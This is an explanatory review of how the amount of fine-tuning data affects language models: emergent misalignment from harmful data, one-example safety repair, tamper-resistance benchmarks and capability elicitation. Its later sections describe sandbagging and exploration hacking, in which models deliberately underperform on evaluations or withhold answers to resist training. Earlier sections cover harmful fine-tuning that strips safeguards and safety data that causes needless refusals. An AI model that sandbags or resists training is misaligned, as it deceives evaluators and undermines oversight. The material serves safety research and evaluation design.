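The experiment has other limits. Kaplan measured the reasoning-on doses on different servers, and the original model's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. Most doses had only one training run. Both models are small, and reasoning may hide less of the change in larger ones. The basic effect did extend to financial advice. Fine-tuning on risky rather than prudent advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points, and Qwen's by 6 with reasoning on, though Qwen's drop was only marginally significant.

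### Harmful examples in the prompt

Kaplan also tested whether reading harmful examples is enough to change a model's behavior without training on them. Before each test question, the original Qwen saw 100 earlier medical exchanges, written as if it had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, its self-interest score differed by no more than 1 point between the runs where all 100 answers were harmful and those where all were correct, and any true difference was probably no more than 2.5 points. Qwen gave no harmful answers to the medical questions it completed.

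However, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model left 55 of 790 test questions and 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. It answered all of them after fine-tuning on correct examples.

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so a hundred of them are not the same dose as a hundred training examples. They are also far fewer than the 6,000 that Kaplan used for fine-tuning, and Kaplan didn't test the prompt examples with reasoning off, the setting in which fine-tuning had its clearest effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful text in a prompt can cause broad misalignment in some models, depending on its content and how the prompt presents it. Kaplan's result is therefore good evidence about one model with reasoning on, but not about prompts in general.

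### Gradual or sudden change

Most of the evidence favors a gradual response to dose, though the test or the model's reasoning sometimes hides it. The main evidence for a sudden change comes from within single training runs. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues found that the direction responsible for misalignment formed over a narrow range of training steps, in several model families and sizes. A rank-1 adapter suits this measurement because its weights form two vectors, so a sharp turn in their path during training is easy to see.

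Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, didn't consistently find the reported transition when they repeated the experiment, so *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* goes too far in calling such transitions established. The model's answers also may not change at the same moment as a jump in the weights. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the weights.

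In July 2026, Nadaf studied the very beginning of training using a continuous measure, the difference between the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B gives to prewritten misaligned and aligned answers. The first update on insecure code already pointed toward the misaligned answers, slightly more than the first update on the same code presented as educational. This first measurement predicted which questions would shift most later in training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375.

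This argues against the model staying unchanged until a late jump. The change may still not have been slow and even, because most of the predicted movement could have happened within the first 20 steps. The effect of bad intent was also small, about 7% of the push shared by both kinds of training, and training on ordinary harmless conversations pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than insecure code did. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Most of what Nadaf measured at the first step was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning.

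A second experiment in the same study varied the dose without training the model. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had found a small set of directions in the model's activations that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. As these directions were added at increasing strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the directions Nadaf had found throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, but the model also stopped learning the bad advice it was being trained on.

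The curve rises slowly at first and then faster, but part of that shape may come from the cutoff. Nadaf notes that the judge used only about ten scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often it gave one of them. In the experiment, misalignment changed gradually as the researcher adjusted the activations directly, but fine-tuning could still change those activations abruptly.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured the dose by training loss, which shows how well the model has learned its training data. In most of the combinations of model and data set, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell. Changing the learning schedule didn't make a model much less misaligned on other questions unless it also learned the bad data less well. These results are evidence that broad misalignment increases gradually as a model learns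 the narrow task. However, the loss sometimes fell very quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment could appear to change suddenly when plotted against training steps.

The clearest candidate for a threshold in the number of examples comes from *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), in which Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on up to 5,900 examples of bad advice, with twelve runs for each selection of data. After one pass over the full set of bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers to broad test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) had about the same effect or a slightly larger one, while training on 1% (59) had little effect.

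The half-effect dose for this data would then lie between 59 and 295 examples, but runs with fewer examples also had fewer updates. With a batch size of 16, there were four updates for 59 examples, about 19 for 295, and 369 for the full set. The training procedure also made the first ten updates smaller than normal, so the shortest runs ended before the updates reached full size.

Paulo and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate how much each example contributes to misalignment. They then repeated the smaller sets until the model received about as many updates as it did with the full set. With this repetition, the 1% of examples with the highest estimates produced most of the full effect, and the 1% with the lowest produced almost none. Without it, different selections of 5% of the data gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%. The threshold therefore cannot be a single number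 of examples, even for one model and one subject.

Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by estimated influence and found that the misalignment rate generally rose with influence. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower, and the most influential group gave a rate about 20 points higher. We would expect this pattern if examples differ in influence by degree, but not if a few special examples caused the whole effect.

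These results also suggest that the share of harmful examples matters more for emergent misalignment than for the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. In OLMo, 295 bad examples on their own had roughly the full effect. In GPT-4o, 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 correct ones left the misalignment score at 0%. The models and tests differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A plausible reason for the difference is that the clean data in the backdoor experiments didn't contain the trigger, so it did little to counteract the poisoned examples, whereas correct health advice trains the model to do the opposite of what incorrect health advice teaches. A figure such as "25% incorrect" would then describe the balance between good and bad examples in that data set, and far fewer bad examples could be enough without good ones to counteract them.

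## How much it takes to reverse or resist the change

Correct health advice seems to counteract incorrect advice in the same data set, so good examples also have a dose-response curve. Safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, work similarly. Developers can mix them into the training data or use them afterward to repair a model. They can also try to make the original model harder to change.

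### Safety examples in the training mix

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured an early dose-response curve for safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took three pretrained models that had no safety training and fine-tuned them on 20,000 instruction-following examples from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read.

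Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data) and had fallen substantially by 500 to 1,000 (2.4 to 4.8%). The paper's headline figure is 3%. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, even with 2,000 safety examples.

The safety examples also caused needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, and the model with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of them. That puts 2,000 examples clearly outside what pharmacologists call the therapeutic window, the range of doses that help without unacceptable harm. With only 50 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so the test can't show precisely where the window ends.

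Potency depended on wording as well. Safety examples phrased as questions protected less well against harmful instructions than the same requests phrased as instructions.

Alpaca is harmless, so these safety examples had little to counteract. Qi and colleagues ran a harder test by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with refusals. If their scores change linearly between 10 and 50 refusals, about 23 refusals achieve half of the largest reduction in harmfulness they found, or roughly one refusal for every four harmful examples.

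### Repair with a single example

A refusal example can have far more effect after harmful training than during it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, then trained each model on one safety example, repeated ten times. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Original | After 500 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
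|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 99.1% | 16.4% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 99.1% | 10.3% | 100% | 10.6% |

Doubling the number of harmful examples made almost no difference to the repair, probably because the effect was already saturated at the lower dose. In a separate experiment, ten passes over one example were enough to repair Llama 2 7B, whether the harmful data had contained 10, 100 or 1,000 examples. The same treatment also repaired the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions after 100 harmful examples. The repaired models kept the skills they had learned from harmless fine-tuning, such as writing database queries.

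Zhang and colleagues explain the small dose with the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the weights. The gradient from a single general refusal overlapped with the average gradient from a whole set of refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap, so many different refusals push the weights in much the same direction. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the number of training steps needed doesn't grow with the number of parameters. The proof covers how fast the loss falls on the training example, but doesn't show that the model will refuse other requests. The overlap is better evidence for that.

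The damaged model may also still recognize harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, and the models then fulfilled 97 to 98% of the harmful requests in one test. Yet a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly using the models' internal activations. If the models do still recognize harmful requests, refusal is latent after harmful training, and one example only has to bring it out. Bianchi and colleagues had to teach refusal to models that had never learned it, which took hundreds of examples. The comparison is loose because their safety examples were also diluted among 20,000 others.

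All three repaired models ended below their original rates, which suggests the repair may have made them more inclined to refuse than they were at the start. Zhang and colleagues did not test them on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In a related experiment, they edited Llama 2's weights directly along the refusal gradient and varied the strength of the edit. Harmful answers dropped sharply above a strength of 0.8, but above 1.2 the model began rejecting harmless requests too often. The range of useful strengths was therefore quite narrow for the direct edit, and nobody has measured the equivalent range for repair with a single example.

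### Whether choosing the example is part of the dose

Zhang and colleagues assembled 256 refusals in 11 categories and used an algorithm to choose the single example from them. The algorithm searched for training data that would make the damaged model answer harmful requests as the original model did, while leaving its answers on the user's own task unchanged. The search also requires a copy of the original model, a set of harmful requests and some of the task data, which the count of one example leaves out.

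Picking one item from a list of 256 conveys at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so the search itself passed very little information to the damaged model. The search's practical value depends on how much worse the other candidates are. Zhang and colleagues tried several candidates on a version of Llama 2 7B that, after harmful training, fulfilled 95.2% of harmful requests.

| The one safety example | Harmful requests fulfilled after repair |
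|---|---|
| Three general refusals | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Best of 11 refusals about specific subjects | 0.6% |
| Average of those 11 | 7.4% |
| Worst of those 11 | 16.4% |

Even the worst of these examples removed 83% of the harmful behavior. Every refusal in the table therefore has a half-effect dose for repair below one distinct example, and the choice of refusal affects only the last part of the recovery. All three general refusals worked about equally well, so a person might be able to choose a good one without the algorithm. The same example also worked on several models, so a developer may need to search only once.

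Selecting the example is best counted as part of preparing the data, separate from the amount of training. The repair used one example, shown ten times, and a search through 256 candidates with access to the original model.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so Zhang and colleagues used ten safety examples on GPT-4.1. Its rate of harmful responses fell from 96.4% to zero. The half-effect dose is therefore below ten, but the service's minimum prevents a more precise measurement. On the open models, using more safety examples improved safety only a little further and noticeably reduced performance on the user's task.

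### Realigning a broadly misaligned model

Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied the toxic persona feature, report that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in a misaligned model. Their misaligning data sets had 6,000 examples, but fewer might have been enough to misalign the model. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, 295 examples of bad career advice had about the full effect. The results therefore don't show that reversal takes less data than the original change.

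Rao and colleagues at first found an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The misalignment rate dropped steeply within the first 40 safe examples. The safe data also seemed to protect the model, which stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. In their abstract, they also say that rapid realignment largely disappeared. But in the caption to their plot of the length-matched run, they still describe realignment soon afterward, and in their discussion they describe repeated cycles in both directions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against lasting immunity but weaker evidence against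 fast recovery. It also covers only one model and mainly one data set.

The longer safe answers gave the model more tokens per example. They could also have taught it a different style, which might have kept the risky examples from affecting its answers to the test questions. Rao and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

Other evidence for reversibility involves no realignment data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in the activations of four open models. This returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment, and the opposite adjustment made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The length of training answers can't explain that result.

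A small change inside the model therefore appears able to reverse broad misalignment, and a few hundred examples can be enough to make that change. The figure of 40 examples is not a reliable estimate of the half-effect dose. A better estimate would need several doses of safe answers, matched in length to the risky ones, and test questions that include cues from the misaligning data.

### Resistance as a shift of the curve

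Repair happens after the damage. A resistant model would need a larger harmful dose to begin with, so its curve would lie further to the right. One measure of resistance is the ratio

$$R = \frac{ED_{50}\ \text{with the defense}}{ED_{50}\ \text{without it}}$$

If a defense raises the half-effect dose from 5 harmful examples to 50, R is 10. The ceiling doesn't change, so a large enough dose still has the full effect. A defense that lowers the ceiling would limit the damage at any dose. Pharmacologists similarly distinguish blocking drugs that can be overcome with more of the original drug from those that reduce its maximum effect.

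The table applies each kind of defense to the invented curve from the first section, with a starting score of 2%.

| Harmful examples | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense (ED50 = 5, Emax = 90%) | 46% | 67% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted curve (ED50 = 50, Emax = 90%) | 5% | 9% | 46% | 87% | 90% |
| Lower ceiling (ED50 = 5, Emax = 40%) | 21% | 30% | 39% | 40% | 40% |

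At 50 examples, the two defenses look about equally good. At 10, the defense with the shifted curve looks much better, and at 500 it looks almost useless. A study that stopped at 50 examples could show that harmfulness had roughly halved, but not whether 500 would undo the protection.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A practical defense can then only make harmful fine-tuning require more data or training, which shifts the dose-response curve to the right. If they are correct, a claim that a defense works is incomplete unless it states how much fine-tuning the defense can withstand.

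### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses built in. The attacks included several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data, and changes to a model's internal activations. For each model-attack pair, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, measured from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT.

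A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but have become too incapable to be very useful. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the limit. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. In preliminary tests on larger models, harmful fine-tuning on 64 examples raised harmfulness to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, both higher than for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

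One of the built-in defenses, TAR, is a form of tamper-resistant training. The developer simulates harmful fine-tuning while training the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack has less effect. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because StrongREJECT also grades the quality of answers, the lower score under TAR may be partly due to the model being less capable.

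Hossain and colleagues tested seven defenses on each of three models. Four left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to between 7% and 9%, but its average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

These scores come from the strongest of 40 attempts, so they are close to the maximum effect. The defenses barely lower that maximum, but a defense could raise the half-effect dose tenfold and still get the same score. Detecting such a shift requires testing smaller doses.

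Hossain and colleagues ran one such test, limiting the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data and tuning the defenses against it. A tuned defense called Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned Llama. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every one of these defenses.

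This fits a rightward shift in the dose-response curve, at least for Booster on Qwen3-8B. The size of the shift is unknown because there are only two doses, and they differ in several ways. The weaker dose was also very small. With batches of 16, for example, 64 steps would use 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. Booster's protection at that dose is useful against accidental contamination of a data set, but it is little evidence of how Booster would perform against someone who trains only on harmful examples.

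### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps or "maybe a couple hundred at best".

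Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the effect of a training step depends on the size of the update, the data and the batch size. For example, a model that withstands 2,000 small updates may fail after 100 large ones.

The two kinds of test also bound the dose in opposite directions. If a safeguard holds through a developer's 5,000-step attack, the dose needed is above 5,000 steps, but only for that data set and those settings. If an outside tester breaks the safeguard in 300 steps, 300 is an upper bound on the smallest dose that works. The tester's figure is the one that matters for security, because an attacker with the weights can choose the settings. It can still be too high, since a longer search might find a faster attack.

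Tamper-resistant training uses simulated attacks, so the resulting defense may do well against similar attacks and fail against others. Hossain and colleagues note that several defenses were designed with weaker attacks in mind. The original papers are also hard to compare because four prominent defenses had no safety test in common.

Although tests differ, some safeguards do seem stronger than others, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted for much longer than models with safeguards added later. But a claim of resistance to 10,000 steps, like a half-effect dose, should specify the data, the size of the updates, the amount of ability lost, and how hard anyone searched for a better attack.

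### Defenses from late 2026

SafeHold, which Tian and colleagues published in November 2026, protects models during fine-tuning. It is meant for companies that train models on data their customers submit. At each update, the company also trains the model to refuse the same eight harmful requests and to keep its original probabilities for the first token of the answer.

Tian and colleagues trained five models on 300 harmful examples for two epochs, then tested them on requests for harmful code. Without a defense, the trained models fulfilled an average of 95.1% of the requests, compared with 52.0% for the original models. The rate was 23.1% with SafeHold and 47.4% with the best of five competing defenses.

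The model was trained on 300 harmful examples and eight safety prompts. It saw all eight safety prompts at each of 600 updates, for a total of 4,800 safety exposures, compared with 600 harmful ones. This may explain why the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.3% after the first epoch to 23.1% after the second. Because more harmful training also meant more safety training, the experiment doesn't show how the response changes with the harmful dose alone.

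The results also bear on the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. When SafeHold trained only the first token of the refusal, the models fulfilled 61.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 23.1% when it trained the complete refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, one model often began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so its first token did not reliably predict whether it would comply.

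SafeHold has not met the standard that Hossain and colleagues set. Tian and colleagues used fixed training settings and did not search for a stronger attack. A customer of a fine-tuning service couldn't change those settings, but could submit data designed to overcome the defense. SafeHold was also sensitive to its own settings. On one model, doubling the weight given to the refusals raised the rate of harmful answers from 35% to 59%, and halving it raised the rate to 70%. Tian and colleagues chose the weight that did best on the tests they also used for their main results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

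The defended models needlessly refused only 2.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.3% for the original models. However, the undefended models reportedly refused 59% of these harmless prompts while complying with 95% of harmful ones, an odd combination that casts some doubt on the measurement.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) repairs fine-tuned models without further training. The method extracts a direction associated with safe behavior from the original model and adds it to the fine-tuned versions as a small change to their weights. On eight versions of Llama 3.2 1B, safety scores were on average 4.9 points below the original's, and the repair raised them by 8.5 points. One of the eight was the raw pretrained model, which never had the original's safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss before repair was 3.1 points.

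The patch recovered about 55% of what the Llama versions had lost and 36% of what a family of Qwen models had lost, averaged over safety, cybersecurity, needless refusal and general ability. Han and Takahashi do not claim that it withstands an attacker with access to the weights. The patch is designed so that a user can attach or remove it without retraining, which makes it a repair for safety lost by accident.

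## What the curves imply for capability evaluations

How strong a model's safeguards need to be depends on what the model could do without them. Developers estimate this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with tasks such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the model couldn't easily have done better, so evaluators may fine-tune the model and test it again. If the score stays low, they would like to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

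### From a low score to a missing ability

Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

1. If the model has the ability in latent form, a small dose of fine-tuning brings it out.
2. The evaluators gave at least that dose.
3. Their examples were good enough to bring out the full ability.
4. The model did not resist the training.
5. The score stayed low.

If all five are true, the ability is absent, or at least not latent. In practice the first four are only probable, and the doubts accumulate. Suppose evaluators start with a 30% chance that the model has the ability and give each of those four premises an independent 90% chance of being true. Fine-tuning would then reveal a latent ability 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If a model without the ability always scores low, a failed attempt reduces the 30% to

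$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.34}{0.3 \times 0.34 + 0.7} \approx 13\%$$

With a 70% chance for each premise, the figure falls only to 25%, and the evaluators have learned very little.

Even the low score needs checking. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, distinguishes real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, from spurious ones, which a bug fix or a little training would remove. Its examples of spurious failures include refusals and software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. Evaluators should fix spurious failures or count those attempts as successes. Fine-tuning removes refusals easily, which supports this rule.

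### Redwood Research's argument

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses when a test score can serve as an upper bound on what a model will do in use. It separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates what a person could get out of the model by prompting it or training it further. A team of testers stands in for that person, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the person. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do if real use brings out behavior that the test did not. Most of the essay is about this second, harder case.

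One way to evaluate a model's capabilities is to prompt a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow requests without refusing. This is convenient because developers can use the same version for many tests. Redwood Research argues that the method works if developers can list the ways a model might underperform, if helpful-only training removes most of them, and if the rest are unlikely. Training would probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, because that reluctance would show up in many training tasks. But sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on a few important tests could survive because the training might never cover those tests.

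Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model for the specific capability. A low score is then evidence that the model lacks the capability if a model that deliberately underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, if underperforming there raises its loss or lowers its reward, and if training removes the behavior. Redwood Research expects that removing it will take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse."

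Taylor and colleagues found evidence that the difference between the two methods matters. Their testers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, which is part of making a model helpful-only. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but the sandbagging models' scores mostly got worse, whereas one demonstration of the tested task had been enough to raise them. Earlier studies had more success with anti-refusal training, though their training data was often much closer to the tests.

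Specific fine-tuning can still miss selective sandbagging. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, training has a 50% chance of missing it. If it sandbags on two, the chance of missing both is 22%. Models that sandbag on many tasks are therefore easier to correct, provided that correcting sandbagging on one task helps correct it on the others.

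The essay also lists objections to its own argument. If a model sandbags very rarely, removing the behavior hardly lowers the average loss, so training may leave it in place. Some abilities might not come from training at all. For instance, a future model might be able to learn over a month of use because its shorter-term learning abilities generalized, and developers might have no way to train that skill directly. A sufficiently advanced model might even interfere with how training changes its weights, though Redwood Research treats this as speculative.

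Developers could skip specific fine-tuning if they could show that sandbagging is unlikely. In an essay, Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can devise a sandbagging strategy, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. Redwood judged that models at the time could barely reason about deceiving evaluators. Later experiments found models that could do so when they had enough information about their training, so that assumption is no longer safe.

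### How large a dose is enough

Password-locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover their performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions. An evaluator who trains on ten such questions and sees no improvement therefore has little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, even if ten programs would have been enough to recover its coding ability.

A curve can also be flat at low doses because the ability depends on many separate facts. In the coupon-collector example, the score on the test with five facts per question was only 1% after 50 examples. An evaluator who stopped there could correctly conclude that the ability wasn't latent but wrongly assume that it would be hard to add.

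Whether that mistake matters depends on whether the people with access to the model can fine-tune it. Someone who can fine-tune it can teach it missing facts, so an evaluation meant to bound what people could elicit should use at least as large a dose as that person could use. If users can only prompt the model, a large dose may overstate the risk by teaching an ability they couldn't otherwise get. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully when a prompt contains a certain date. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this from direct training, so success after such training would be weak evidence of what a model would do without it.

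In the sandbagging game, training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the demonstrated moves. On a hacking test, one demonstration raised a sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that the size of such a gain can mislead evaluators about how much a model was hiding.

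The testers never gave the model that hacking demonstration during the game. They had 80 person-hours for the phase in which they could train models, and ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involve using software tools. They trained the model only on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking test, and classified it as honest.

### When nobody can write good demonstrations

Poor demonstrations can cap the response at a low level, as they did for password-locked models trained on an older model's answers. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. If a model can do a task better than any person, human demonstrations will be worse than its best work, and human graders may not recognize that work as better.

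People can partly make up for this with effort. Redwood Research points out that a person could spend a week preparing a demonstration of something a model does in five minutes. But a model's best approach may differ from a person's. In one set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such a model to work like an expert could lower its score.

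Taylor and colleagues also note that demonstrations from another model may disrupt the style of reasoning that a reasoning model has developed. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a demonstration that is clearly correct. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations if evaluators can judge the results.

### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning can't reward a model for answers it never gives. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately withholds its best answers to influence its training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can work by training versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain coding and biology tests, then trying to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. The biology experiment with tool use imitated the kind of training OpenAI used to estimate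 the worst harm its open-weight gpt-oss models could do.

Reinforcement learning did not raise some versions' scores in the evaluation setting. One version passed about 65% of the checks on its code under normal conditions but only about 20% when the prompt looked like a safety evaluation, and reinforcement learning did not change the lower score. A biology version got worse in the evaluation setting while improving elsewhere. Other versions did improve. A coding version with less of the initial training recovered to two or three times its starting score, and one biology version went from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50%.

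The number of training steps was a poor guide to whether the dose was adequate. On another coding test, a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered within 100 steps, while a version trained to underperform still scored low after more than 500. An evaluator looking only at the second model's flat curve could easily have concluded that the model was incapable.

Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model's own attempts, quickly recovered the hidden abilities. Ten updates raised the biology score in the evaluation setting from 80% to 98%, while the coding models took about 80 to 100 updates. The coding demonstrations came from a smaller model, with only high-scoring answers kept, so filtered demonstrations from a weaker model can sometimes be good enough. The updates drew on many examples (a set of 2,560 for biology), so these results don't show that a handful of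 examples would be enough.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would resist without such training. When the prompt said only that they were in training, the models mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When the prompt also supplied a motive and a strategy, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, twelve models found the information in files, and the rate of exploration hacking was 17.9% even with the least information. These tests recorded individual answers, not whether a model could sustain the behavior throughout training, and newer models may behave differently.

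Evaluators have some ways to make resistance harder and to detect it. Jang and colleagues found that tasks with partial credit were harder to resist than multiple-choice questions, because different answers earned different scores, which gave the training something to reinforce. A second model reading the answers could usually tell a resisting model from a weak one. Adding random noise to the weights also briefly raised a resisting model's score, but this test is less reliable than that result suggests. When Taylor and colleagues added noise, the best scores averaged 9% above the starting level on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4% above it on other tasks, and the two sets of results overlapped a lot.

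Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training on good human examples before reinforcement learning begins, or training several models on the best answer that any of them finds. Training on one good answer might then reduce sandbagging further, because a model that sandbags less may produce more good answers for training to reward. The group's work on password-locked models only weakly supports this idea. Reinforcement learning was reasonably efficient, but not as fast as such a feedback loop would suggest.

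During supervised training, a model may be able to tell that it didn't write a demonstration, and could imitate it while continuing to underperform on its own answers. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text irregularly so that the model can't predict which comes next. Success with both supervised and reinforcement learning on comparable tasks would make such resistance less likely, but wouldn't rule it out completely.

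### When to stop raising the dose

Evaluators can deal with doubts about the dose by raising it until the score levels off, and with doubts about the examples and chance variation by repeating the series with other data and seeds. They should decide two numbers beforehand, the largest dose they can afford and the smallest increase in score that would matter. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Start with a few distinct examples and quadruple the number each time. At each dose, choose the learning rate and the number of passes using questions that are not in the final test.
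2. Stop when the score has clearly risen and two successive increases in dose each add less than the amount that matters. If the score has never clearly risen, continue to the largest affordable dose.
3. Repeat the series with several seeds and at least one independent source of examples. Use the highest plateau as the estimate.
4. Report every dose with its score, including the doses that had no effect.

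The table shows an invented series of scores, each averaged over five seeds. The smallest change that matters is 3 percentage points, and the largest dose within budget is 2,048 examples.

| Distinct examples | 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 12% | 13% | 15% | 31% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Written by an older model | 12% | 13% | 14% | 22% | 27% | 28% | 28% |

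With the experts' examples, the last two increases in the number of examples add 2 points and 1 point, so the evaluators stop at 2,048 examples and report a plateau of 53%. The half-effect dose is a little over 32 examples. The older model's examples give an equally flat plateau at 28%, so testing with one data set isn't enough.

The first two doses in the expert series also add only 1 and 2 points. An evaluator who stopped after two small increases would have stopped at eight examples and reported 15%. The rule requires a clear rise first because a flat stretch can be the bottom of the curve as well as the top. If the score had stayed near 12% throughout, the proper report would be "no increase detected with up to 2,048 examples from two sources." Like a censored drug measurement, this result gives a lower bound on the dose needed, if any dose would work.

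Showing that a curve has levelled off can take many runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the worst case estimated earlier, five seeds at each dose leave a standard error of 2.5 points on the difference between two doses. The true increase could then be about 5 points when the measured increase is 1. If the measured increase stayed at 1 point, evaluators would need 22 seeds at each dose to show with 95% confidence that the true increase is below 3 points, or 6 seeds if the standard deviation is 2 points. Evaluators should also avoid reporting the best of several seeds from the final test. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five would on average be almost 5 points too high by chance.

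The series in the table takes 60 training runs, not counting any search for good training settings. If an expert needs half an hour for each example, writing 2,048 of them takes 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The largest dose accounts for most of the work. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, the five smaller doses together add only a third to the training compute, so an evaluator who has the resources for one large run can usually complete the rest of the curve.

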